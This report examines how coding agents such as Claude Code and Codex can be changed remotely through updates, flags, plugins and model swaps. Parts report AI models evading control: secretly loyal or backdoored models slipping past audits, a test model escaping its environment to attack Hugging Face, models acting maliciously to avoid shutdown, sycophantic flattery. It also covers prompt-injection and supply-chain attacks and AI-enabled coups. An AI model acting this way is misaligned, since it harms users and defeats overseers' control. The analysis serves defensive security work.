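# AI assistants and coding agents as remote update channels: who can change what runs on millions of computers

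## How an agent on your computer can be changed from outside

A coding agent is a program in which an AI model reads and edits files and runs commands to finish a task someone has set. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An operating-system assistant is a similar program that comes with the operating system or web browser and can act inside applications and files.

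AI assistants and coding agents keep changing after a person installs them. Companies send out new versions, switch features on and off remotely and replace the AI model behind the program, often without asking each user first. An *update channel* (or push channel) is a standing route by which a company can change software on machines it does not own without each user having to approve each change. Browsers, phone apps and operating systems have had update channels for decades. But an agent also receives commands that a model generates on a company's servers, and runs them on the user's machine. This raises the question of whether agents give a few AI companies a new and concentrated power to run code on other people's computers.

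*Code-execution authority* here means the practical ability to decide which commands or programs run on a machine, whether or not any contract grants it. The *AI provider* is the company that trains or serves the model. The *client* is the part of the agent that runs on the user's machine and passes the model's requests to the operating system. The AI provider often supplies the client too, but it doesn't have to. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that a user can point OpenAI's Codex client at any server that follows the same interface, including one that runs another company's model.

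### From a request to a running command

Suppose a programmer opens a terminal in a project folder and types "fix the failing tests", the example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

The client first assembles a long text, the prompt, and sends it over the internet to the provider's servers, where the model runs. In Codex, Bolin writes, the prompt holds:

- a system message, which has the highest priority
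- a list of tools the model may call on, one of which runs shell commands
- standing instructions
- a description of the sandbox, meaning the boundary that the operating system enforces on the files and network addresses a process can reach
- a note of the current folder
- the programmer's own words

The client supplies nearly all of the model's input, but OpenAI's server supplies the system message, so the model receives at least one thing the user's machine never sent.

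The model's answer is also text, either a message for the programmer or a request to use a tool. In Codex, a tool request is a short structured record with the name of the tool, the command and the folder to run it in. The request has no effect on the computer until the client acts on it.

The client then checks the request against its own rules. Depending on the permission mode, which determines which actions need a person's approval, it may run the command at once, ask the programmer, or pass the command to an automatic classifier that blocks risky ones. If the command is allowed, the client runs it as an ordinary process with the rights of whoever launched the agent. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) conclude in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that an agent on a personal laptop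 has the same access as its user, including to stored passwords and login keys.

A cautious user can limit what the agent's commands can do by running it under a restricted account or inside a container, a walled-off environment with its own files. But the sandbox Bolin describes covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from other suppliers have to provide their own protection.

The first command probably runs the test suite. The client adds the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. Given the error, the model requests a search of the source files, then the contents of the relevant ones, then an edit, then another test run. The loop stops when the model replies with a message and no tool request. Bolin notes that a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls.

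The programmer typed four words. A remote server sent back commands as text, and the client ran them. What runs therefore depends on the model and on the client, including its settings and add-ons. Someone who changes either can make the same four words lead to different commands.

### Four routes of change

Four things can change an agent's behaviour from outside: a client update, a change to remote settings or feature flags, an extension, and a model change. Claude Code provides an example of each, though its example of a model change is not clear-cut.

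**Client update.** Claude Code, if installed with Anthropic's own installer, checks for new versions at startup and periodically while it runs. Anthropic sends each new version as a complete executable, which the client downloads in the background, stores in a folder of versions, and switches to the next time the user starts the program. By default the client gets each release as soon as it ships, while a "stable" channel runs about a week behind. People who installed through a package manager such as Homebrew or apt have to update by hand unless they set up automatic updates. The download comes from a distribution server. Anthropic's *Data usage* shows this connection as separate from the one that carries prompts and model outputs.

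**Remote settings and feature flags.** A feature flag is a value that the client fetches from a server to turn part of an installed program on or off. The feature's code is already on the disk, and only the value changes. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes an example. On several subscription plans, Claude Code normally starts in auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and the user gets few prompts. In the first session after installation, the client may not have fetched its flags yet, and the session can then start in manual mode, where the client prompts the user before it edits a file or runs a shell command. The next session starts in auto mode. The rule for when the user must approve an action has changed between the two sessions without a program update, and at most the stored copy of the flags is different.

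Remote settings work in a similar way, but a customer can write them. In a company that subscribes to Claude Code, an account owner can do this in Anthropic's web console. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, clients fetch the settings from Anthropic's servers at startup and every hour after that, and keep a copy on disk. Most changes reach sessions that are already running. One of Anthropic's examples makes every client in the organisation run an audit script after each file edit. Because that is a shell command, a user in an interactive session must approve it first. Automated runs have nobody to ask, so they apply it for that run without approval. Owners can also send standing instructions for the model, which never need approval because Anthropic classes them as text for the model rather than a command.

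**Extensions.** A plugin for Claude Code can bundle written instructions for particular tasks, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and tool servers, which give the model extra abilities through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). One plugin, commit-commands, adds commands for saving and publishing code changes. According to Anthropic's *Discover plugins*, the client checks the plugin's marketplace for updates after a session starts and replaces the copy on disk. The running session keeps the old version unless the user reloads, and the next session loads the new one. Automatic updates are on by default for most official marketplaces and off by default for third-party ones. The updates come from the plugin's publisher, who may be neither the AI provider nor the maker of the client.

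Some extensions change without any plugin system. A project's configuration file may make the client start a tool server from a public software package without specifying a version, so the same line can fetch different code next month. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,171 public code repositories that contain agent configurations. Of the 1,063 assembled setups that declared MCP tools, 24.5% named at least one package without fixing its version. The search favoured projects that advertise their agent tooling, and the study counted declarations, not what happened on anyone's machine. The figure is good evidence that leaving out the version is common in such projects, but it does not measure how often this has led to harm.

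**Model change.** The provider switches or retrains the model on its own servers, and the client gets its answers from the new one from the next request onward. Nothing on the user's disk has to change. Clean public examples are hard to find. Claude Code lets a user choose a model by a short name such as "opus", and Anthropic's *Model configuration* states that these names "update over time". But the version history on the same page ties each switch to a client release. On Anthropic's own servers, "opus" moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 with client version 2.1.280, so that change was delivered partly through a client update.

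The system message in Codex is a clearer example of server-side control. OpenAI writes this message on its servers and could change it at any time. Every Codex client connected to those servers would then use the new prompt from its next request. This would change the model's instructions but not the model itself. Retraining a model without changing its name would affect the user in much the same way. In either case, the agent may run different commands, and the user has no new file to inspect.

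### Who might send a harmful change

Ordinary update channels matter to security because the machine already trusts the software that receives the updates. Somebody approved that software once, at installation, and since then the operating system has let it run and the firewall has let its traffic through. It installs what it receives, so an attacker who gets into the channel can skip the hard step of persuading people to run something unfamiliar. A digital signature shows who released an update, but a validly signed update can still do damage. Vyskočil and colleagues consider it especially devious when a minor upgrade turns a previously sound component malicious. The recent attacks they cite include one in March 2026 on Axios, a component that programs use to make web requests, and one in May 2026 on the client software of the AI company Mistral.

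A harmful change to an agent could come from three kinds of sender, and different protections work against each.

The provider can change an agent from outside, and so can an insider who misuses the provider's access. Vyskočil and colleagues write that the vendor can read the user's prompts and files and execute arbitrary commands in the user's environment, and that nobody who uses a commercial service can avoid this. "Arbitrary" is a little strong, since the client's permission rules and any sandbox can limit the commands, but the company that serves the model often writes the client too. The researchers' system, Terok, confines coding agents to containers, but it is explicitly not meant to solve the problem of whether the vendor's model can be trusted. As an alternative, they suggest running an open model on one's own hardware, which removes the remote provider. Many of the leading models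 are not available for that.

An outsider can also change an agent by taking over its update channel, for example by stealing a publisher's credentials or breaking into a tool server. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, describe how a compromised tool server, rules file or software dependency can feed an agent instructions or commands that it executes. The outsider can do this without access to the AI provider's systems. Some attacks don't need an update channel either. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in a file, web page or message, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. This works only on agents that read the text, whereas a malicious update reaches every machine that installs it.

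The last is a misaligned model, meaning one whose own tendencies depart from what its makers and users want. Nobody at the company intends harm or has broken in. The model passes whatever tests the company ran and is released like any other. Vyskočil and colleagues list this separately from the risk of an untrustworthy vendor, as an agent acting on bad intentions that no one gave it, and refer to Anthropic's research on models that behaved maliciously to avoid being shut down. If somebody at the provider planted the tendency on purpose, it counts as an insider attack, even though it might look identical to the user.

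Which defenses work depends on who or what is behind the change. A signature check can stop an outsider who lacks the signing key, but not an insider who can get a build signed, and it doesn't cover a misaligned model on a remote server. Tests before release might catch a misaligned model but will miss anything an outsider swaps in afterwards. The threat of prosecution may deter an employee but is unlikely to deter a model.

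A sandbox limits what a command can reach, regardless of who is behind it. This works only while the sender can't loosen the sandbox, and some of its settings can come from a server. Claude Code now prompts users in interactive sessions to approve remote settings that weaken the sandbox's isolation. According to Anthropic, versions before 2.1.251 applied those settings without asking.

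## Three views of who holds the power

Most writers on the dangers of coding agents agree that an agent can do a lot of damage on the machine where it runs, but they disagree about who is likely to cause it. On the *new-power view*, agents give AI providers a new kind of authority to run code and concentrate that authority in a few companies. On the *ordinary-update view*, AI providers have the same power as any other maker of self-updating software, and the same things limit it. On the *hijacking view*, the main danger is outsiders who take over agents or their updates.

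No single text states any of these views in full, so a reader has to piece each one together from several. Some of the writers who supply a premise would reject the view it supports.

### The new-power view

1. A coding agent's model chooses which commands to request, and the client runs the ones it allows with the user's rights.
2. The provider can change the model on its own servers. Every client that connects to those servers then gets its requests from the changed model, and no new file arrives on anyone's machine.
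3. Whoever controls a model's training can give it a purpose that users, auditors and most of the provider's own staff don't know about.
4. A few providers supply the models behind most coding agents.

A few companies, or a few people inside them, can decide what runs on a very large number of machines they don't own, and they are less likely to get caught than earlier software makers were.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) and *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rely on the mechanism in the first premise, which the previous section described. Both papers are about relays, the intermediary services through which many agents reach a provider. Luo and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of a provider that controls the model. The papers are good evidence that whoever controls the model's replies has a lot of control over the machine, but they don't address whether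 providers would misuse that control.

In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after negotiations over military use of its models broke down. In a court filing that March, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the department argued that Anthropic could disable its technology or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations if it felt that the military was crossing the company's red lines. The dispute isn't about coding agents, and the department was defending its own decision, but it was describing the power this report examines, a supplier's ability to remotely change what a customer's system does.

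The idea that someone could give a model a hidden purpose comes from work on *secret loyalties*. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests when nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the *principal*, might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor. Someone must have instilled the loyalty deliberately, so a tendency that emerges from training by accident doesn't count. If a company publishes a rule that its model should favour the company's products, that loyalty doesn't count either, because it isn't secret.

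Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two axes. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. *Action breadth* is how far the model chooses its own means. Suppose a model is secretly loyal to a foreign intelligence service. If it is narrow on both axes, it might insert a specific flaw whenever a certain password appears in a project. If it is broad on both, it would look for chances to help the service in every task and work out how to do so itself. A mixed case is a model that waits for the password and then uses its own judgment.

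A narrow loyalty is much like an ordinary backdoor, which a malicious programmer could hide in a software update. A broad loyalty has no real equivalent in conventional software, because a conventional program can't judge a situation its author never thought of. So if the power is new in kind, and not just larger, that is mostly because of broad loyalties, which also have the least evidence. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained narrow loyalties into open models and found that auditors who could only test the models from outside mostly missed them. It is not yet known whether anyone can build a broad loyalty with current methods.

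The closest real case that Kwon and colleagues offer involves xAI's model Grok 4. In July 2025 people noticed that it consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended. This is fairly weak evidence for the new-power view, because the behaviour affected answers in a chat rather than commands on a computer, and because people noticed it.

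In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) is most concerned about states and the leaders of AI companies. Senior executives and technical leads have direct access to the training systems, can use versions of the models without the usual refusals, and can bypass security and monitoring rules.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) explains why so few people might be enough to seize power. In the past, anyone attempting it needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The paper names three things that would make a coup easier: AI systems with secret loyalties, AI systems openly loyal to a single leader, and a small group's exclusive access to powerful AI.

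Their argument is about armies and governments, but the point about refusal also applies to coding agents. An engineer who wants to hide something harmful in an ordinary update often has to get it past colleagues who can read the code. For now, training a frontier model also takes many people. Banerjee expects an attacker to wait until AI systems can do AI research on their own, and then have one install a secret loyalty. Banerjee thinks secret loyalties will become a serious risk "probably within a few years".

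That timing applies to a catastrophe on the scale of a coup. Running a harmful command on a programmer's laptop takes much less, and a narrow loyalty of the kind Lamerton and Roger have already trained might be enough.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses a fictional scenario to show why the small number of models matters. In late 2028, a handful of coding agents write the vast majority of American code. Chinese intelligence, which used to break into systems one at a time, poisons the training data of a single model. The model then adds subtle flaws to projects it recognises as American, but rarely enough that they pass for normal mistakes. The company behind the model finds out nine months later, and by then nobody can tell which of the systems updated in the meantime are safe.

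The attackers in this scenario are outsiders, so someone who holds the hijacking view could also cite it. But an insider at the company would have the same reach without having to steal anyone's credentials. The harm in the scenario also spreads through the code that the agent writes, so it can reach people who have never installed an agent, through ordinary updates from banks and software companies that have.

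### A misaligned model would not have to break in

The arguments above all involve a person with a plan. A version of the new-power view needs no such person:

1. A model can run commands on users' machines because its provider has released it and users have connected their clients to it. This is true whatever the model's own tendencies are.
2. Training can produce a model with harmful tendencies that nobody intended, and tests before release can miss them.
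3. The provider would release that model like any other.

A misaligned model would therefore have permission to run code on all of those machines from the day it was deployed, without having to steal a password or hijack an update.

Banerjee and Aarne partly cover this by listing misaligned AI agents among the actors that might tamper with a model, alongside states, insiders and terrorist organisations. The point about ordinary release follows from how update channels work. It changes what a defender should look for, because security teams watch for break-ins and an ordinary release wouldn't involve one.

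It is less clear how much such a model could do. Each copy works in its own session on one user's task, under whatever permission rules and sandbox that user has. To achieve anything large, many copies would have to act together. They might manage this without communicating, since copies of the same model tend to respond alike to the same cue. But any of the thousands of users involved could notice, so such a plan seems fragile unless the individual actions look harmless.

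The misaligned case is harder than the insider case in one way, because even if developers catch a misaligned model, the next training run may produce another for the same reasons. Banerjee points out that every secret loyalty has an attacker behind it, whom a company can fire and a court can convict. The two dangers could also combine. In the discussion under Davidson and colleagues' post, one participant argued that someone attempting an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

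### The ordinary-update view

1. Operating systems, browsers and security tools have update channels to more machines than coding agents do, and many of them run with higher rights than the user has.
2. For decades their makers have been able to push harmful code to all of those machines.
3. Several things restrain them. Signatures show who released an update, a scandal would damage the company's reputation, rivals are ready to take its customers, and users can uninstall the program.
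4. AI providers are under the same restraints.

On this view, AI providers have a familiar kind of power, and less of it than Microsoft, Apple or Google. The controls that work for other software are also the right ones for agents.

The risk is older than coding agents. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had hidden a backdoor in validly signed updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. Up to 18,000 customers had installed those updates. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file without releasing a new version of its program. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

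The comparison of reach and rights supports the ordinary-update view. Windows alone runs on more than a billion machines, and its updates can replace any part of the system. A coding agent normally has only the rights of the person who started it. Anyone who installs one has already trusted several other companies with broader rights.

The argument is less secure when it comes to the restraints, because each of them works differently for a model than for a program.

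A signature on a client update doesn't cover the model's replies. Luo and colleagues explain that agents connected through a relay act on replies without checking whether the model produced them. They propose that the provider sign the parts of each reply that contain commands, so that software on the user's machine can reject anything a relay has altered. This would give a model's commands roughly the same protection as ordinary updates. A provider could still sign a harmful command, as any software maker can sign a harmful update.

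**Reputation.** Customers leave a company over harm they notice. Banerjee and Aarne note that an outage costs a provider revenue straight away, so providers work hard to avoid outages. Providers also have a reputational reason to keep their models free of tampering, but Banerjee and Aarne find that this problem gets too little attention, and they doubt that the market alone will pay for the necessary research. Kwon and colleagues concede that market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with a loyalty that a company is open about, but they object that a secret loyalty is designed to escape such scrutiny. That seems right, though it also applies to some extent to a well-hidden backdoor in ordinary software.

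**Competition.** Switching to another provider can be easy. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, a user whose agent goes through a relay can change providers by editing one address, with no change to the client. Nagashima (2026), in *Coding Agents in KVM*, describes a free tool that sets up a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, for agents to work in. By default, it installs Codex, Claude Code, two open-source agents and a program for running models locally. Nagashima includes them because ready-installed alternatives make switching easier and reduce dependence on any one vendor, but acknowledges that several agents take more maintenance than one and that limited hardware may force a user onto a weaker local model.

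Competition also lets people use one company's model to check another's. Banerjee suggests giving models from several companies the same problem and having them verify each other's work. A single attacker is unlikely to have got into all the companies, so the honest models should expose the disloyal one. But Banerjee cautions that if alignment is very hard, every company's model may be misaligned, so switching or cross-checking wouldn't help much. Banerjee also thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead of the rest, leaving no equal to check it against.

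Uninstalling an agent stops it from running more commands but doesn't undo the ones it has already run. Nagashima similarly warns that a user who deletes a virtual machine after a break-in still has to cancel the login tokens stored in it, because the attacker may have copied them.

The court case between Anthropic and the Defense Department tested several of these restraints. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reports that the company told the court in April that it cannot see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon can test them beforehand. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes a hearing in May, where Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that doesn't trust the model could simply stop doing business with the company. The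 government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that trust was the main issue. Judge Katsas remarked that even without the worry about a kill switch, the government was still concerned that the model is unpredictable.

Dunbar's argument sums up the ordinary-update view, and the customer did leave, but the Washington Examiner reported that the president's February 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's services came with a planned six-month phase-out. A programmer can switch agents in an afternoon, but an organisation that has built its work around one model may have to keep relying for months on a supplier it distrusts.

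In *Secret agentic AI*, a programmer's essay, Seemann (2026) shares the new-power view's suspicion of providers but recommends an ordinary defence, code review. Seemann imagines a hostile state that sets up a cheap coding service behind a shell company, then uses it to copy customers' code and plant backdoors. Customers can't review the model's billions of numbers, but they can review what it writes, and Seemann advises treating each contribution as if a stranger on the internet had sent it. Seemann accepts that this makes human reviewers the bottleneck and thinks they always were. This is good advice for code that waits to be merged, but it helps less with the commands an agent runs while it works, since these may take effect before anybody looks at the result.

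### The hijacking view

1. Agents read web pages, documents, packages and messages that outsiders can write, and they can't reliably tell information from instructions.
2. They act on this text with the user's rights and often with little supervision.
3. The documented attacks on agents and their updates came from outsiders. Nobody has documented a provider deliberately turning its agent against its own customers.

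*Conclusion:* Defenders should put their effort into isolating agents and checking what they read and install. Misuse by providers is a secondary concern.

Security researchers made the case for most of this during 2026. *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (Krebs on Security, 2026) quotes several of them. James Wilson of the security news show *Risky Business* worries that agents remove the old boundary between data and code. Wilson won't use an agent without isolating it, for example in a virtual machine behind a strict firewall, but thinks "a lot of people are just spinning this up on their laptop". Roi Nisimi and Saurav Hiremath of Orca Security warn that an attacker already inside a company's network could plant instructions in overlooked data fields and let the company's own trusted agents carry them out. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences for a living,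 found hundreds of badly configured installations of the agent OpenClaw open to the internet, exposing passwords and private messages. O'Reilly doesn't expect this to stop people from using agents, and asks only whether security can adapt fast enough.

An experiment from the summer of 2026 shows that an attacker may have to do very little. Many websites now publish files of instructions for AI agents, called llms.txt. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) discusses the work of researchers at an Israeli startup, who looked at 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and other big firms and found 8,265 such files. In 120 of the files, each on a different site, the instructions pointed to a software package or web address that nobody had registered.

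The researchers registered a few of the missing names and published harmless packages under them that contacted the researchers' server when run. The first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. Records of which program started each installation showed that Claude, Codex and a third agent, Hermes, had started some of them.

The companies had published the files in good faith, and none contained a malicious instruction. The danger came from a name that anyone could claim. "The trust model is broken," said Alon Hertz, one of the researchers. He added that both agents and the people supervising them treat suppliers' documents as ground truth.

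Other researchers see the weakness in the design of agents rather than in one company's product. Researchers cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* argue that letting an agent decide what is safe to run gives attackers a new target, because they can persuade the AI instead of the human. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) advises treating an agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer. Trent's examples include a flaw that the company AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all failed to verify that the plugin code they fetched was the version a marketplace had approved. An outsider who exploited the flaw could have reached the users of all four agents, more than any one provider could reach alone.

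In real attacks, outsiders have also got harmful instructions or software into official releases of two coding assistants, Amazon Q in 2025 and Cline in 2026. On October 29, 2026, the company behind the Cursor code editor found a malicious extension in its marketplace under the name Claude Code. Cursor's *Security notice* states that Anthropic had not made the extension and that it affected at most 5,000 users. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it gathered information about the machine and tried to open a hidden route for remote access. Luo and colleagues cite a survey of 428 relays in which nine inserted code into the model's replies and 17 accessed login details that the investigators had planted as bait.

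The published cases are a good reason to defend against outside attackers first, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk from the provider. Outside attackers often leave traces, such as a strange package or an unexpected connection, and Cursor could publish a list of these traces for users to check. A provider that changed its model on purpose would leave much less on the user's machine, so the published cases would probably be mostly about outsiders even if providers sometimes misbehaved.

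A model can also cause harm on its own. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model running a security test with its safeguards off broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI planned the attack, and no outsider was steering the model. The incident doesn't show that a provider has misused an update channel, because the model wasn't a released agent on a customer's machine.

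### Where the views part

The three views are largely compatible. Outsiders may well be the most common danger now, while the provider remains the one with the greatest reach. How much weight to give each view depends on five questions.

**Is a model change like pushing code?** If a provider can train a model to run a chosen command on chosen machines, then retraining is another way to push code, and it leaves no file behind. If the effects of training are too unpredictable for that, a changed model is more like a new employee than a new program. Seemann leans towards the employee comparison and suspects that spyware would more likely sit in the software around the model. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that retraining can work like pushing code, at least for narrow loyalties.

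The new-power view is right only if a harmful change can reach many machines before someone stops it. A provider that releases changes to a few users at a time has a better chance of catching a harmful one early, whether the cause is an insider, an intruder or a misaligned model. The fake extension in Cursor's marketplace reached thousands of people at most, but a change to a popular model could affect everyone who uses it.

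If the client's permission rules block dangerous commands regardless of the model's output, controlling the model gives a provider much less power than controlling the machine, which supports the ordinary-update view. But if the provider can relax those rules remotely, they protect users only from outsiders and from a misaligned model, not from the provider.

People who distrust an ordinary update can often delay it and examine the file. When a model runs on a remote server, they usually have nothing to examine, though other arrangements are possible. If Anthropic's account of classified settings is accurate, the Pentagon can test a model before deploying it, and the company can't alter it afterwards. The ordinary-update view fits that customer well, but it fits a programmer with a standard subscription much less well.

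The three views imply different legal rules. If providers have no more power than other software makers, general rules on product security and computer misuse may be enough. Someone who holds the new-power view would want duties that apply to the model itself, such as a requirement that people who didn't make a change review it before it reaches users. Someone who holds the hijacking view would want rules on securing marketplaces, packages and relays, and many of the companies that run those don't train models.

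## Is changing the model the same as pushing code?

A company that wants a certain command to run on its customers' machines could write it into the next client update, or train the model to request the command and leave the client to run it. The result on the machine may be the same. But a model change is less dependable than an update, because training only makes the model more likely to request the command, and it is much harder for outsiders to examine.

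| | Client update | Model change |
|---|---|---|
| File on disk | A new program file that anyone can copy and study | None |
| Signature | The publisher can sign the file, and the machine can check it | The secure connection identifies the server, but nothing identifies the model |
| When it can act | Whenever the program runs, or on a schedule it sets up | Only while a session or scheduled task is sending prompts |
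| Permission checks | The update can rewrite them | Each command has to pass them |
| Certainty of effect | High, since the code contains the command | Lower, since training shifts probabilities |
| Targeting | Possible, but the victim's file differs from everyone else's | Possible by account, or by a cue in the prompt |
| Traces | The file itself | A record of the commands, but no copy of the model |
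| Reversal | The user can reinstall an old version, if one is available | Only the provider can bring back the old model |

### Less control over the machine

A changed model cannot affect a laptop with no agent session open, because the model produces nothing until a client sends it a prompt. But some sessions run unattended. The Claude Code changelog from Anthropic (2026) mentions a /loop command that repeats a task at intervals, and tasks that users schedule to run in the cloud. One allowed command could also remove the need for an open session by setting up an ordinary scheduled job that runs without the model.

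Permission checks make a bigger difference. A client update can replace the code that asks the user for approval, whereas a changed model's commands still have to pass through that code and any sandbox. A model change is therefore much less powerful than a client update if the user reads every command before approving it, but almost as powerful if the user has turned off both approval and the sandbox.

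### Easier to aim and harder to trace

A provider that sent a doctored client update to one customer would risk getting caught, because the customer's file would no longer match everyone else's, and two people can compare files in seconds. Comparing a model's replies wouldn't reliably expose tampering, because they vary from one request to the next even when the model hasn't changed.

Providers already switch some users from the model they selected to a different one as a safety measure. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's classifiers monitor Codex conversations for signs of hacking and send suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. According to OpenAI's help pages, its extra checks can depend on recent account activity as well as on the request. No one has shown that a provider has used this kind of routing against a customer, but providers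 routinely control which model a particular account gets. A provider could also give everyone the same model but train it to behave differently when the prompt contains something specific, such as the name of a company's project.

A model switch can show up in a user's logs. In the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Codex subscriber reports that the agent became slower and felt different one afternoon in February. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. Vaughan, writing in April, describes a notice that tells users about the rerouting. But the model's name in such a log comes from the provider's server, so the log would look the same if a provider retrained a model and kept the name.

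The agent's commands stay on record if the client saves its sessions. An investigator could then see that the agent copied a file to an outside address, but would have to examine the model to find out why, which only the provider can do.

### Changes the user didn't choose

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and made it the default Fable model in Claude Code. Many users had saved the older Fable 5.1 as their model. According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code changed those saved settings to "fable", a name that now refers to the newer model. This happened immediately on the individual Pro and Max plans, but only after the organisation allowed it on the Team and Enterprise plans. Users could switch back to the old model with one command.

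The entry is in the client's version history, so a client release probably delivered the switch, but what it changed was the user's model setting. Users who had picked a specific version now had a name that points to whichever version Anthropic makes the default, and they had to notice the change to undo it.

Going back to an older model also works only while the provider still offers it. In June 2026 OpenAI withdrew two older models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers but kept them available through its paid API. One subscriber in the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions* called GPT-5.3-Codex the most reliable model for working on existing code and described the change as a "pricing rug pull".

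### Changes the provider didn't intend

Providers have also changed their models' behaviour by accident, and several have published explanations. These explanations are the best public evidence that a change on the server reaches people's sessions without them doing anything. They also show how poorly the companies could predict the results.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated evaluations and a small user trial had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. It didn't announce the update beforehand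 because it expected the effect to be subtle. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A model can also behave differently when nobody has retrained it. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems lowered the quality of Claude's answers. InfoQ (2025) reports that one sent requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst hour. Another corrupted the output of three models for between four days and just over a week. The third, a compiler fault, affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. In its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic listed Claude Code among the affected products and thanked users for the detailed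 reports that helped it find the bugs.

Users began complaining in mid-September 2025 that OpenAI's Codex was getting worse, although OpenAI's measurements showed no decline. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a week-long investigation found no single cause. The team did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It also confirmed that the model sometimes deleted and rewrote a file when an edit failed, which could lose the file if the agent was interrupted in between. To narrow the search, the engineers removed more than 60 feature flags and planned to remove 80 more. With that many flags, even the provider may struggle to work out which one changed the behaviour.

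The problems that Claude Code users reported in March and April 2026 came from the layer around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

- From March 4 to April 7, a lower default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The agent went on issuing commands with less and less record of why.
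- From April 16 to April 20, an instruction to keep answers short. One later evaluation found that this cost 3% in performance.

The deletion bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of testing and use by Anthropic's own staff. Users noticed the decline first, and for a while the company couldn't tell their reports from the usual complaints. None of these changes altered the model itself, yet just two sentences about length made its code measurably worse.

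Training meant for one setting can also spread a habit well beyond it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also grew in responses without it. Users' complaints led OpenAI to notice the pattern in November 2025, but it found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4 in March 2026. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too. OpenAI had to add a written instruction to Codex to suppress the habit there.

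Somebody trying to plant a harmful habit would face the same difficulty, because the habit might show up in ordinary sessions and be noticed. An attacker would train the model to prevent this, though, whereas OpenAI wasn't trying to confine the goblins.

Grok 4, xAI's model, is similar in one respect, because its habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions seems to have come from the model's own inference. On July 11, 2025, Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). Others had already noticed it because users could see the searches. xAI explained, in a statement Willison quotes, that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, identified xAI as its maker, and searched for what the company or Musk had said. By July 15 xAI had added a line to the system prompt telling the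 model to rely on its own analysis. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company also promised to fix the underlying model. Changing the prompt took days at most, but the tendency in the model took longer to deal with, and outsiders couldn't check whether it had gone.

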